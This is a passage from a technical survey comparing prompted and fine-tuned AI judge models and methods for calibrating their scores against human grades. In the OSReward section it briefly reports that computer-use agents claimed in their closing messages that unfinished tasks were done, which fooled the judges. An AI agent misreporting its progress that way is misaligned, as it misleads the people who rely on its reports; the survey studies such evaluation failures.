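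Better prompts can also fix some errors without any training. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two chatbots' answers to each of ten math questions, in both orders, and GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials. When the prompt told it to solve the problem first, it failed in six. Even then, it sometimes copied a mistake from the chatbots' answers. In one case it counted 20 integers from −14 to 4, as one of the chatbots had, although it correctly counted 19 when it solved the problem on its own. When the researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem separately and added its solution to the judging prompt, it failed in three.

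Adding three sample judgments to the prompt worked less well. GPT-4 gave the same verdict on 77.5% of pairs of very similar responses when their order changed, up from 65.0%, but its agreement with people hardly changed, and each call cost four times as much.

### The MT-Bench study

The best-known evidence for prompted judges comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions that Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2023. The questions are split evenly among eight categories, such as writing, math and coding, and each has a follow-up. In one, the chatbot has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. Six chatbots answered the questions, from the weak LLaMA-13B to GPT-4. Fifty-eight labelers, mostly graduate students, each compared answers to at least 20 questions, and together they cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged every pair of answers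 in both orders, and the team counted a verdict that changed with the order as a tie.

Agreement here means the probability that two different judges, picked at random, give the same verdict on a random question. These results are for the first turn of each conversation.

| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | A person and the human majority | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties left out | 85% | 81% | 90% | 50% |
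| Ties included | 66% | 63% | 81% | 33% |

GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than they agreed with each other. Part of that edge comes from noise in individual votes, so the human majority is a better comparison. A judge that always sided with the majority would agree with individual people 90% of the time without ties and 81% with ties. GPT-4's agreement was five points lower without ties and 15 points lower with them.

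The much-quoted 85% agreement also covers only the easier comparisons, because it excludes ties. That removed more than a third of all comparisons, including every pair on which GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the answers. Agreement also rose with the gap in quality between the two chatbots, from about 70% when they were close to nearly 100% when one was far better. A developer comparing this month's version of a model with last month's will probably see agreement closer to 70%.

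GPT-4 did about as well on 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, where it agreed with users 87% of the time when ties were excluded and 64% when they were included. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model reached 83% and 84% without ties, but those figures cover fewer verdicts because the two models' preferences changed more often with the order of the answers.

When a labeler's vote differed from GPT-4's verdict, the team showed the labeler GPT-4's explanation. Labelers called the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The explanations may have pointed out something they had missed. But GPT-4 also wrote a fluent explanation for the wrong total in the bookstore example, so some of these labelers may have been persuaded by a mistake.

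### How much agreement depends on the task

MT-Bench covers one kind of judging, and later studies looked at others. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han and colleagues prompted 54 general models to grade 1,994 answers to factual questions. Three people had graded each answer, and both the people and the models had a reference answer. 36 models passed the first test, which required a correlation of at least 0.80 between a model's scores and the average human score.

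The second test takes the model's average kappa with the three people, subtracts the average kappa among the people themselves, and divides by the standard deviation of the human figures. Of the 36 models, 23 came within one standard deviation of the people, and another four agreed with the people more than the people agreed with each other, so half of the 54 models graded at a human level. But the standard deviation comes from only three pairs of people, so whether a model falls just inside or just outside the cutoff doesn't mean much.

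These results support prompting, but newer models aren't always better judges. Among Meta's 70-billion-parameter models, kappa fell from 0.811 for Llama 3 to 0.798 for Llama 3.1 and 0.786 for Llama 3.3. GPT-4.5 reached 0.806, while the chat version of the newer GPT-5 reached 0.720, about the same as the original GPT-4. The study doesn't explain the decline. A judge given a reference answer needs little knowledge of its own, and much of the disagreement may be about when an answer deserves half credit.

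Bavaresco and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with over 70,000 human-labeled items. They used the original instructions to the human annotators as the prompt where these were available, which makes the study a good test of whether a general model can apply a new rubric immediately. GPT-4o's results varied greatly.

| What GPT-4o judged | Measure | Agreement with people |
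|---|---|---|
| Which response follows an instruction | Kappa | 0.84 |
| The same, with pairs designed to mislead | Kappa | 0.58 |
| Whether a summary is true to its source | Kappa | 0.72 |
| Whether a sentence is grammatical | Kappa | 0.34 |
| Safety of medical answers | Kappa | 0.01 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | Kappa | −0.24 |
| Steps in solving school math problems | Spearman | 0.82 |
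| Chinese–English translation, 2023 set | Spearman | 0.17 |

Some models gave explanations instead of grades on the safety questions, and the team replaced those replies with random labels. Random labels pull kappa toward zero, so they can't account for a score of −0.24.

No single model was best throughout. The small open-weight model Mixtral-8x7B beat GPT-4o on grammar, 0.55 to 0.34, and Llama-3.1-70B matched GPT-4o's average kappa of 0.28 on the tasks with categories. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, adding examples or rewording the prompt brought no systematic improvement. On graded tasks, every model agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts and models both rely on surface features. The models also agreed with people more closely on human-written text than on text from other models, the kind an evaluator usually has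 to grade.

These models are now two years old, and a current model would probably do better on many of the tasks. But a user can't tell from a model's good result on instruction following whether it will grade safety well.

The strength of the prompted model also matters. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) prompted two small open-weight models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to score 300 responses from 0 to 100. Nine people scored the same responses. The correlation with the average human score was 0.28 for the Llama model and 0.34 for the Qwen model, and the Llama model's scores were 23 points too high on average. The Llama model gave 97.3% of the responses the same score all three times, so checking only its consistency would not have revealed how poorly it agreed with people.

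The human ratings in that study had an average correlation of 0.97 with each other, so noisy labels can't explain the poor results. But both judges were 2024 models, and the responses came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, whose output looks little like a modern chatbot's. Tiwari did not test a fine-tuned evaluator on the same responses, so the study is evidence against small prompted judges but doesn't show that training would have fixed them.

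### JudgeBench and the link between solving and judging

The claim that judges improve as general models do has better support when the task is to find errors. Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench from pairs of GPT-4o responses: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on math and 42 on programming. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and got credit if it chose the correct response both times, or once with a tie the other time.

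The team also asked four models to solve the original problems themselves. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the problems and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.6% on solving and 64.3% on judging, and Llama-3.1-405B scored 57.7% and 56.9%. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro was clearly better at judging, with 40.3% on solving and 47.1% on judging. On programming problems, however, all four models were better at solving than at judging. Still, if judging depends this closely on solving, every advance in general reasoning should also produce better judges.

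Scores on JudgeBench have risen quickly. With the same prompt, GPT-4o scored 56.6%, the reasoning model o1-preview 75.4%, and o3-mini 80.9% at its highest setting. GPT-4o was at a disadvantage because the pairs came from questions it answered inconsistently. On a second set built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses, that model's score dropped from 64.3% to 44.8%. But a bias against one model can't explain the later gains.

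Most of the 2023 evaluators did badly. PandaLM scored 13.1%, the largest JudgeLM 35.7% and Auto-J 36.6%. A judge that must be right in both orders would score about 25% by guessing, so PandaLM was below chance, the smallest JudgeLM was at chance, and the others were above it but still weak. Tan and colleagues treat 50% as random guessing and so describe nearly all the fine-tuned judges as worse than random. They suspect that the training data contained too few hard examples to teach any reasoning.

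Newer training data did help when Skywork, a Chinese company, fine-tuned two Llama 3.1 models as judges. The 8B judge scored 53.4%, compared with 40.9% for its base model, and the 70B judge scored 57.4%, compared with 52.3%. The stronger base model gained less, as we would expect if the case for prompting is right. The trained and untrained models used different prompts, which may explain some of the difference.

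Skywork's scalar reward model, also built on the 8B Llama, did better still at 62.3%, close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 64.3%. Tan and colleagues conclude that reward models can match much more powerful prompted models. But a reward model scores each response separately, so changing the order can't change its verdict, and guessing gives it 50%, compared with 25% for a judge that reads both responses together. Its 62.3% is therefore a weaker result than the same score from such a judge. In programming, four of the five reward models scored exactly 50%, no better than guessing.

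### FARE, a trained evaluator with a modern base model

The older evaluators were built on old base models, so comparing them with newer prompted judges was unfair. In October 2025, Xu and colleagues at Salesforce provided a fairer comparison with FARE (Foundational Automatic Reasoning Evaluators). They trained two evaluators on 2.5 million samples and also reported results for the base models they started from.

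The samples cover five tasks. Besides choosing between two responses and scoring one response, the evaluators learned to find the faulty step in a solution and to decide whether an answer is correct, with or without a reference answer. About 1.4 million samples came from existing datasets, which people and leading models had labeled. Xu and colleagues found that these contained too much chat and too little reasoning, so they made the rest themselves in two ways:

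- They took correct tool calls, the commands with which a model operates other software, and inserted errors such as an extra argument or a value of the wrong type.
- They took questions with known answers, collected up to 20 responses to each from a pool of 12 models, and graded the responses against the answer. A correct and an incorrect response to the same question then formed a pair.

Few of these samples came with a written critique for the evaluator to imitate. One option was to have a stronger model write critiques, but a student trained on another model's text has to learn from sentences it would rarely produce itself. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem but takes a lot of computing power and can be unstable. Xu and colleagues chose a method in between, called iterative rejection sampling:

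1. Take a new batch of samples and have the current model write four judgments of each.
2. Compare each verdict with the label. If at least one is correct, keep one of the correct judgments at random. If none is, drop the sample.
3. Fine-tune the model on the judgments it kept, starting with samples on which all four attempts were correct and ending with those on which only one was.
4. Repeat with the updated model and a new batch.

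Each round is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that the model wrote the target text itself.

Like a verdict-only reward, the filter doesn't check the reasons given for a verdict. If a model is right with probability p, at least one of its four attempts is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁴, so a model that guessed between two responses would pass on 94% of pairs. The team also removed the critique from some of the samples to train the model to give only the verdict, so that users can skip the critique to save time.

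The larger evaluator, FARE-20B, started from gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. FARE-8B started from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base, which the team first trained on another model's output. The table gives consistent accuracy on three tests, so random guessing scores 25% on each.

| Judge | Trained as an evaluator | JudgeBench | ReasoningJudgeBench | When2Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 52.3% | 43.6% | 64.8% |
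| FARE-8B | Yes | 55.7% | 51.1% | 80.3% |
| gpt-oss-20B | No | 59.4% | 50.5% | 61.3% |
| FARE-20B | Yes | 64.3% | 57.1% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | No | 70.3% | 58.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5 | No | 84.9% | 79.6% | 75.8% |
| Atla Selene 8B | Yes | 21.1% | 12.4% | 56.0% |

Training on 2.5 million samples raised the 20B model's JudgeBench score by about five points, or 17 of the 350 pairs. A user could have gained more than twice as much by switching to the larger gpt-oss-120B, and GPT-5 scored 15 points higher than gpt-oss-120B.

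By contrast, training helped on When2Call, which tests the judging of tool use. FARE-20B beat its base model by 15 points, and FARE-8B beat GPT-5 by almost five, probably because the training data contained many tool calls with deliberate errors. On ProcessBench, which tests finding the faulty step in a math solution, FARE-20B scored 84.4, compared with 73.9 for its base model and 84.6 for GPT-5. Training helped most on specific skills that general models had not yet mastered and for which the team could easily produce examples.

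In code review, the main training raised the 20B model's score on judging the quality of software tests by 11.7 points. Another round of training on only 15,000 pairs of programs added another 10.5 points, and the resulting model beat gpt-oss-120B on average across three programming tasks.

Training can also leave a judge with a serious fault, as it did with Atla Selene 8B. The model scored 21.1% on JudgeBench, which is below chance, probably because its verdicts often changed with the order of the two answers. On a similar test that showed each pair in only one order, it scored 53.3%, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, so the low JudgeBench score doesn't mean that it preferred wrong answers.

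These tests all have right and wrong answers, so none of them measures agreement with people. GPT-5's 20-point lead over FARE-20B on JudgeBench shows that it was much better at recognizing errors. It might have a smaller lead, or none, at predicting which of two sound answers a person would prefer. Kimi-K3, for example, did far better on JudgeBench than on Chatbot Arena votes. FARE's mixture of labels also means we can't tell how much of its improvement came from human judgments.

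### Trained and prompted judges on the same human labels

Zheng and colleagues, whose study made prompted judges popular, also made an early comparison of prompted and fine-tuned judges on human labels. They fine-tuned Vicuna-13B, a 2023 open-weight chatbot, on 20,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. Before fine-tuning, the model often failed to follow the required format, so they turned it into a classifier that could only output A, B or tie. They tested it on the same 3,000 votes they had used for GPT-4.

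Excluding ties, the fine-tuned Vicuna agreed with users 85.5% of the time and GPT-4 87%. With ties included, the gap was wider, 56.8% to 64%. On a set of pairs of near-identical answers, Vicuna gave the same verdict in both orders at most 16.2% of the time before fine-tuning and 65.0% afterward, the same as GPT-4. Training on 20,000 human votes therefore brought a small, unreliable judge close to the best model of the day, at least where users had a clear preference.

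*Interaction-as-a-Judge* repeated this kind of comparison in 2026 with much newer models. Its human labels come from a website where users ask two anonymous models to build the same web page, game or app, try out both results and vote. The team kept only votes from people who had spent between one and ten minutes on the two results. They trained a reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-9B on 20,160 votes and tested it on 6,858 votes from July 2026, all cast after the training votes. The prompted judges were Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna.

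To imitate the users, a computer-use agent (a model that operates a mouse and keyboard) tried out each website in up to 30 steps. The judges then received the code, a screenshot and a recording of the session. The trained reward model agreed with the voters on 70.2% or 70.8% of the pairs (the paper gives both figures, in different passages), while the prompted judges agreed on at most 69.1%.

The trained model's lead of one or two points is probably not due to chance, given this many votes, but it is smaller than the effect of the recordings. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 65.6% to 69.1% when it saw recordings of the websites in use as well as the code. A team with a prompted judge might therefore gain more by showing it what people see than by training a replacement. When both models had only the code, the trained model's lead was larger, 69.7% to 65.6%.

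The team picked both prompted judges because they were cheap. GPT 5.6 Luna is the weakest of three models in its family, and a separate test gives some indication of how the other two might have done. Judges had to recognize broken features in a game, and Luna found 65.2% of them, the middle model Terra 68.0% and the strongest, Sol, 71.1%. A similar improvement in predicting votes would have erased the trained model's lead. But recognizing broken features is closer to finding errors than to predicting taste, and the trained model might also have improved with size. In a trial on games alone, a 27B reward model agreed with voters on 71.4% of pairs, compared with 70.2% for the 9B version.

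Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested stronger prompted models in *OSReward*. They collected 1,019 records of agents trying to complete tasks on websites, phones and desktop computers. Three people independently judged whether each attempt succeeded, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The team then gave the last five screenshots and the written log of each attempt to 27 prompted models and to two of its own evaluators, called OS-Shepherd.

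Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with the human verdict on 89.7% of the attempts and GPT-5.5 on 89.5%. OS-Shepherd-35B agreed on 85.6%, behind about a dozen of the prompted models, but it cost a small fraction as much to run as the leaders. The team also selected 284 hard cases, mostly ones the annotators had disagreed on. About 70% of these were failures, so a judge that always answered "failed" would have scored about 70%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging a judge's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures. On this measure, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.7%, GPT-5.5 67.0% and OS-Shepherd-35B 64.3%.

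Sun and colleagues trained OS-Shepherd on nearly 100,000 judgments from strong prompted models rather than from people, keeping only attempts on which the models almost all agreed. Prompting appears to win this comparison, but a cheap model came close to models like those that supplied its training judgments. The comparison doesn't show how a model trained on the human verdicts would have done.

The errors in the study suggest that human labels could help correct mistakes that prompted models share. Every prompted model's most common mistake was to accept an unfinished task as a success, often because the agent claimed in its closing message that it was done. Adding more models hardly helped, since they misjudged the same attempts. A majority vote of three top judges beat the best single judge by only about a point. When models share a mistake like this, an evaluator trained on their labels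 may learn it too, while labels from people who checked the screenshots can contradict it.

### What a decisive comparison would look like

*Interaction-as-a-Judge* compares a model trained on human votes with prompted models, but only cheap ones. Sun and colleagues test strong prompted models, but the evaluator they compare them with was trained on model labels. A decisive test would compare an evaluator trained on human judgments with a strong prompted model, using the same human labels, the same held-out items and current models for both.

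The trained evaluator should start from one of the strongest open-weight models and learn from votes cast before a fixed date. The test should also include the same model without that training, to separate the effect of the labels from that of the base model. Both should be compared with the best closed models available at the time. The people prompting those models should be allowed to refine their prompts on the same training votes, because otherwise the test would compare months of work with a first draft.

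All the judges would then be tested against the same later votes, with each pair shown in both orders. Several people should vote on each pair, so that readers can see how close each judge comes to the human majority. The results should separate questions with a right answer from matters of taste.

The test would also have to be large. If exactly one of the two judges is right on a fifth of the pairs, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about √(0.2/n) for n pairs, or 1.4 percentage points for 1,000 pairs. Detecting a one-point lead at two standard errors would take about 8,000 pairs, more than *Interaction-as-a-Judge* had. If the trained evaluator beat its own base model but lost to the best closed model, training would still be worthwhile for teams that need a cheap or private judge. It would have to beat the closed model as well to show that training on human labels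 adds something that general progress in models does not.

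## The case for leaving the judge's weights alone and learning a correction

A team with a few hundred human grades may have too few to train a good evaluator, but it can use them to learn how a prompted judge's scores differ from people's and correct the scores. Subtracting 23 points from the scores of Tiwari's Llama judge, for instance, would make their average match the human average, though the judge would still rank the responses badly. When the rubric or the judge changes, the team only has to refit the correction, as *Quantiles, Not Points* notes.

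### Quantile matching

Judges are seldom wrong by the same amount everywhere. A judge may be generous to poor responses and about right on good ones, so the correction has to differ from score to score. Quantile matching does this by comparing positions within two sets of scores. Testing specialists use the same method to make results from different versions of an exam comparable. If 60% of the judge's scores are 4 or lower, and 60% of people's scores are 3 or lower, a 4 from the judge becomes a 3. In symbols,

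g(j) = F_H⁻¹(F_J(j)).

Here F_J(j) is the share of the judge's scores that are j or lower, and F_H⁻¹(p) is the lowest score s for which at least a share p of the human scores are s or lower.

Suppose a judge scores ten responses 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5 and 5, and people score them 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5.

| Judge's score | Share of judge's scores at or below it | Share of human scores at or below the matching score | Corrected score |
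|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 30% are 2 or lower | 2 |
| 4 | 60% | 60% are 3 or lower | 3 |
| 5 | 100% | 100% are 5 or lower | 5 |

The judge's average falls from 4.2 to 3.6, which is closer to the human average of 3.1. The correction is incomplete because the judge used only three scores, and the formula can't separate responses that have the same score. All four 5s stay at 5, although people gave only one 5. The formula always matches the judge's highest score with the highest human score, so it can't fix a judge that gives top marks too freely.

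The formula also doesn't use information about which human score belongs to which response. Linear regression, a more familiar correction, uses it to fit a straight line that predicts each response's human score from its judge score. When the two scores are only loosely related, the line is fairly flat and most predictions land near the average, so the corrected scores include fewer 1s and 5s than people give. Quantile matching keeps more of the spread in the human scores.

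### How well corrected scores match human scores

In *Quantiles, Not Points* (November 2026), a team at the freelance marketplace Upwork tested 17 corrections to the judges' scores. GPT-5, Kimi-K3, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-30B made more than 62,000 judgments, grading responses from five datasets on five-point scales. The team fitted the corrections on 70% of the data and tested them on the rest. Fourteen of the 17 were significantly better than the raw scores.

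| Median result | Raw scores | Quantile matching | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the human score, in points | about 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Responses with exactly the human score | about 42% | 55% | 56% |
| Earth mover's distance, in points | about 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

The earth mover's distance is the average number of points scores would have to move to turn the judge's distribution into the human one. In the example with ten responses, it falls from 1.1 to 0.5. Quantile matching ranked first overall in the test, largely because it is designed to minimize this measure. Linear regression did about as well on the other two measures. A team that only wants scores close to people's can use either method, but one that wants to estimate how many responses people would grade 1 has good reason to choose quantile matching.

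Neither correction needs much data. When the team fitted a correction to 200 human grades, its result was typically 5% to 6% worse than the best it reached at any point. With 100 grades, it was about 9% worse.

The corrections worked poorly on one dataset, BiGGen Bench, where each prompt has its own rubric. A judge may be lenient under one rubric and strict under another, and a single correction fitted to both would average the two errors. The team therefore recommends fitting a separate correction for each rubric or quality.

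Calibration also narrowed the gap in error between smaller and larger judges. Averaged over the corrections, the gap between gpt-oss-20B and GPT-5 shrank from about 0.14 points to 0.02. But this doesn't mean the smaller model became as good as GPT-5 at telling which responses are better.

### Why the ranking stays the same

Quantile matching can turn two different judge scores into a tie, but it never reverses their order. Every score that is 3 or lower is also 4 or lower, so F_J(4) is at least as large as F_J(3). A larger share never maps to a lower human score, so g(4) is at least as large as g(3). The same reasoning applies to any two scores.

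The correction therefore leaves Spearman's correlation unchanged unless it creates new ties. In the Upwork test, the median correlation with people was 0.494 both before and after calibration, even though the median included some corrections that could reverse the order.

This limit matters little if a developer wants to set a pass mark or estimate an average human grade, but a great deal if the judge has to pick the best of eight candidate answers. The correction can still change the ranking of whole models, because their average scores can change order even when individual responses don't. With the map from the example, a chatbot with two 4s and a chatbot with a 3 and a 5 both average 4 before the correction, but afterwards the first averages 3 and the second 3.5.

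No formula that uses only the judge's score can separate two responses that both received a 4. A correction that improves the ranking needs more information about the responses.

### Regression on the judge's reasons

One source of information is the explanation the judge writes. A judge might give two summaries a 4 but mention a factual error in only one of them. Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative LLM Judges*, convert the explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then fit a regression that predicts the human grade from the embedding φ(e) and the judge's score b:

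f(e, b) = θ · φ(e) + wb + c.

The regression fits θ, w and c to the human grades. If θ and c are zero and w is 1, the formula returns the judge's own score. With enough data, the regression should therefore do at least as well as the judge on squared error, the measure it minimizes. But θ contains 4,096 numbers, so the regression could fit noise when there is little data. To reduce that risk, the team added a penalty on large values.

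They tested the regression on two judges, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Prometheus 2 (7 billion), a successor to the 2023 evaluator. They trained it on 859 human grades of summaries, on a scale from 1 to 7, and about 2,000 of chatbot responses, on a five-point scale. For comparison, they also fine-tuned both judges on the same amount of data.

| Judge and task | Squared error: unchanged | Regression | Fine-tuned | Spearman: unchanged | Regression | Fine-tuned |
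|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2, summaries | 6.35 | 2.63 | 3.62 | 0.315 | 0.292 | 0.330 |
| Prometheus 2, chatbot responses | 2.23 | 1.43 | 2.13 | 0.152 | 0.244 | 0.300 |
| Llama 3.1, summaries | 4.70 | 2.70 | 3.07 | 0.212 | 0.176 | 0.211 |
| Llama 3.1, chatbot responses | 2.19 | 1.37 | 2.16 | 0.186 | 0.243 | 0.153 |

The regression had the lowest squared error in every row. It also took about one minute of processor time to train, compared with 14 to 27 minutes for fine-tuning.

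But errors this low are easy to reach. Based on the counts of human grades that Sahoo and colleagues publish, a program that gave every response its dataset's average grade, without reading it, would have a squared error of about 2.87 on the summaries and about 1.56 on the chatbot responses. So most of the improvement comes from learning which grades people usually give. The correlations better show whether the regression learned anything about individual responses, and they rose on the chatbot responses but fell on the summaries. The fine-tuned judge ranked responses better than the regression in three of the four rows.

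Another version of the regression compares two responses by subtracting one embedding from the other. On pairs in which one response contains a deliberate flaw, it raised the Llama judge's accuracy from 61.5% to 80.0%, while fine-tuning reached 72.3%. On a second dataset, where GPT-4 had supplied the preferences, it scored 63.5%, below both the best unchanged Llama judge (71.0%) and the fine-tuned one (77.0%). Neither result measures agreement with people, but both fit a pattern the team found when it varied the amount of data. The regression can beat fine-tuning when labels are scarce, but fine-tuning often overtakes it when they are plentiful.

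### Modeling how people and judges differ

A correction can also use measurable features of the responses, such as their length. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, built a statistical model called Bridge on the assumption that people and judges respond to the same underlying quality, but that certain features push the judge's opinion away from people's:

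Z_J = βZ_H + γ₁X₁ + γ₂X₂ + …

Z_H and Z_J are the strengths of the human and the judge's preference, and each X is a feature. Nobody can observe Z_H directly, so the fitting takes three steps:

1. Find the probability that the judge gives each possible verdict, either from the model's output probabilities or by asking it the same question 50 times.
2. Convert those probabilities into a single number, Z_J.
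3. Fit a logistic regression for ordered grades that predicts the human labels from Z_J and the features. This gives β and each γ.

Rearranging the equation then gives an estimate of the human preference, Z_H = (Z_J − γ₁X₁ − γ₂X₂ − …)/β.

For GPT-4.1 on Chatbot Arena votes, the γ for length was −0.54. Suppose β is 1, positive values favor response B, and Z_J is −0.2, a slight preference for response A. If B is one standard deviation longer than A and the other features are equal, Z_H is −0.2 + 0.54, or 0.34. The correction changes the preferred response from A to B, which quantile matching cannot do.

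All six judges in the study favored long responses less than people did, on both datasets, which is surprising because researchers often criticize judges for favoring length. On Chatbot Arena, the judges also favored creativity less and bold text more than people did. Reducing a judge's preference for long responses could therefore move its judgments further from people's. These are associations, however, and don't prove that responses won votes because of their length.

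Maia Polo and colleagues fitted Bridge with 20 to 320 human labels and no features. On average over the six judges, it improved both accuracy and the reliability of the predicted probabilities. Adding features sometimes helped further, but the largest gains came without them. When it has no features, Bridge can use only the judge's own opinion, so it mostly corrects the scale and how close a call must be to count as a tie. There is less evidence for the part of the model that can reorder responses.

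### Learned rubrics

A correction can also consist of text. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, start from the observation that models tend to write vague criteria, such as clarity, which two good responses may both meet. They used about 35,000 pairs from HelpSteer3, the collection of human preferences that Hong and colleagues also drew on, to build a bank of more specific criteria:

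1. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120B reads pairs of responses and writes criteria that separate the preferred response from the other one.
2. The same model compares the two responses on each criterion. A response gets one point if it passes and the other fails, and a quarter of a point if the model considers it the better of the two on that criterion.
3. Training fits a weight for each criterion and a small network that picks the relevant criteria for a prompt. The aim is for the weighted total to favor the response people preferred.
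4. Pairs that come out wrong, or only just right, go back to the first step. So do new responses that gpt-oss-120B writes to be plausible but worse than the preferred one.

After three rounds, the bank held about 1,000 criteria. For a new prompt, the method picks six before the judge sees any response.

In one test case, a user wanted a polite email saying that they had no partners yet and would follow up later. One response said only that, while the other added unrequested topics such as language practice sessions. The learned criteria included sticking to the requested content and correctly favored the shorter email. Criteria that people had written for this prompt rewarded completeness and favored the longer one. When a user asked for help polishing a self-introduction for graduate school, however, the learned criteria wrongly favored a neat list of suggestions over the revised text.

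The main test was RubricBench, a set of 1,147 pairs that its creators chose because their surface features often mislead judges. With the learned criteria, gpt-oss-120B's accuracy rose from 55.2% to 82.8%, almost the 83.1% it reached with human-written criteria. The team then gave the same bank of criteria to four other judges without further training. Across all five judges, average accuracy rose from 57.4% to 80.6%. Because the criteria are text, they also work with closed models, and a team can keep them when it replaces its judge.

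On three general benchmarks, however, average accuracy rose only from 87.0% to 87.2%, and accuracy on safety questions in one of them fell from 83.3% to 72.4%. The bank also required far more human labels than the other corrections. Since a model wrote the criteria and decided which responses met them, the bank may contain that model's biases.

### Corrections inside the model

Two further methods leave every weight unchanged but alter what happens inside the model as it reads a response. One, soft prompt tuning, trains only a few extra vectors placed in front of the prompt. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) uses 32 such vectors. For Llama 3.1 8B, that means training about 131,000 numbers, compared with the model's 8 billion weights.

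Their data were 9,615 chatbot replies to online shoppers, which people had graded for bias, toxicity and personalization. The team trained separate vectors for each quality in each of four open-weight models. Agreement with people, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose in all 12 combinations. The largest model, Qwen 3.5 9B, ended up ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra on all three qualities, though the team gave the OpenAI models only a short rubric.

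Some of the judges started with very low agreement. On toxicity, Llama 3.1 8B had an alpha of −0.54, partly because it reversed the scale, and flipping its scores raised alpha to 0.39. Quantile matching can't fix this mistake because it preserves the order of the scores, but giving the model the full guidelines written for the human graders raised its alpha to 0.64. The trained vectors did even better, but a team should try its own grading guidelines as a prompt before it trains anything.

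With trained vectors, Qwen 3.5 9B graded as well without a written rubric as with one. Without the rubric, the grading standard consists only of the numbers in the vectors, which nobody can read or edit as they could a rubric.

Human-Residual Steering makes its correction deeper in the model. Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, wanted a judge to predict the whole spread of human grades for a response, for example that half of all people would give it a 2 and half a 4. Their method works on the hidden state h, the list of numbers that one layer of the model passes to the next:

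h′ = h + αVa(x).

The columns of V are a small set of directions in which the method can push the hidden state. A linear formula uses the hidden state and the judge's original assessment to compute a(x), which sets how far to push in each direction for response x. The number α sets the overall strength. The model's remaining layers then process h′ as usual and produce the corrected grades.

To train V and the linear formula, the team compared the predictions with each person's grade using the ranked probability score, which penalizes a near miss less than a distant one. Suppose the judge gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to the grades 1, 2 and 3. The probability of a grade of at most 1 is then 0.2, and the probability of a grade of at most 2 is 0.7. If a person chooses 2, the ideal values for these two probabilities are 0 and 1, and the penalty is 0.2² + 0.3², or 0.13. If the person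 chooses 1, both ideal values are 1 and the penalty is 0.8² + 0.3², or 0.73.

The table gives average results for Qwen2.5-7B. The Jensen–Shannon distance measures how far the predicted distribution of grades is from the human one, where 0 is a perfect match. Spearman's correlation covers only the 11 tests, out of 14, that use ordered grades.

| | Jensen–Shannon distance | Spearman with average human grade | Trained numbers |
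|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged judge | 0.565 | 0.449 | none |
| Best correction of the output alone | 0.377 | not reported | fewer than steering |
| Human-Residual Steering | 0.352 | 0.579 | 115,000 |
| Fine-tuning on the spread of grades, with LoRA | 0.338 | not reported | 10.1 million |

Steering achieved 94% of fine-tuning's reduction in distance while training about 1/88 as many parameters, though its lead over the best correction of the output was small. It also raised Spearman's correlation from 0.449 to 0.579, which is more important because it means the ranking of responses improved. The best of the other frozen-weight methods compared on ranking averaged 0.474. There is no Spearman figure for the fine-tuned judge, so fine-tuning might have improved the ranking more than steering did.

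The method has drawbacks that simpler corrections avoid. It needs access to the model's hidden states during training and use, so it doesn't work with a closed model. Lyu and colleagues also report that the method makes some good predictions worse, and that its advantage is uncertain when there are few human grades to learn from.

### Corrections go stale too

Critics of fine-tuning say that a trained evaluator is tied to one task, and so is a correction. A correction that turns a judge's 4 into a 3 reflects how one judge and one group of people graded one set of responses. If the graders on the next task are more lenient, the judge's 4 may already be right, and changing it to a 3 would introduce an error.

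Afrin and Shihab tested this in September 2026 in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*. Thirteen judges gave the probability that an answer was correct in eight areas, including school mathematics, programming and summarization. The researchers fitted corrections in one area and applied them in another, across 1,176 combinations of judge, pair of areas and answering model. One correction, temperature scaling, divides the judge's log-odds by a constant. With a constant of 2, a stated probability of 0.80 becomes 0.67. Another, Platt scaling, multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds a second.

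Platt scaling fitted in another area had a harm rate of 0.34, while temperature scaling fitted on 16 labeled answers from the new area had a harm rate of 0.09. So a correction fitted in one area often works badly in another, but a handful of labels from the new area can be enough to fit a new one. Part of the difference may be due to the method, since temperature scaling learns only one constant and is less likely to overfit.

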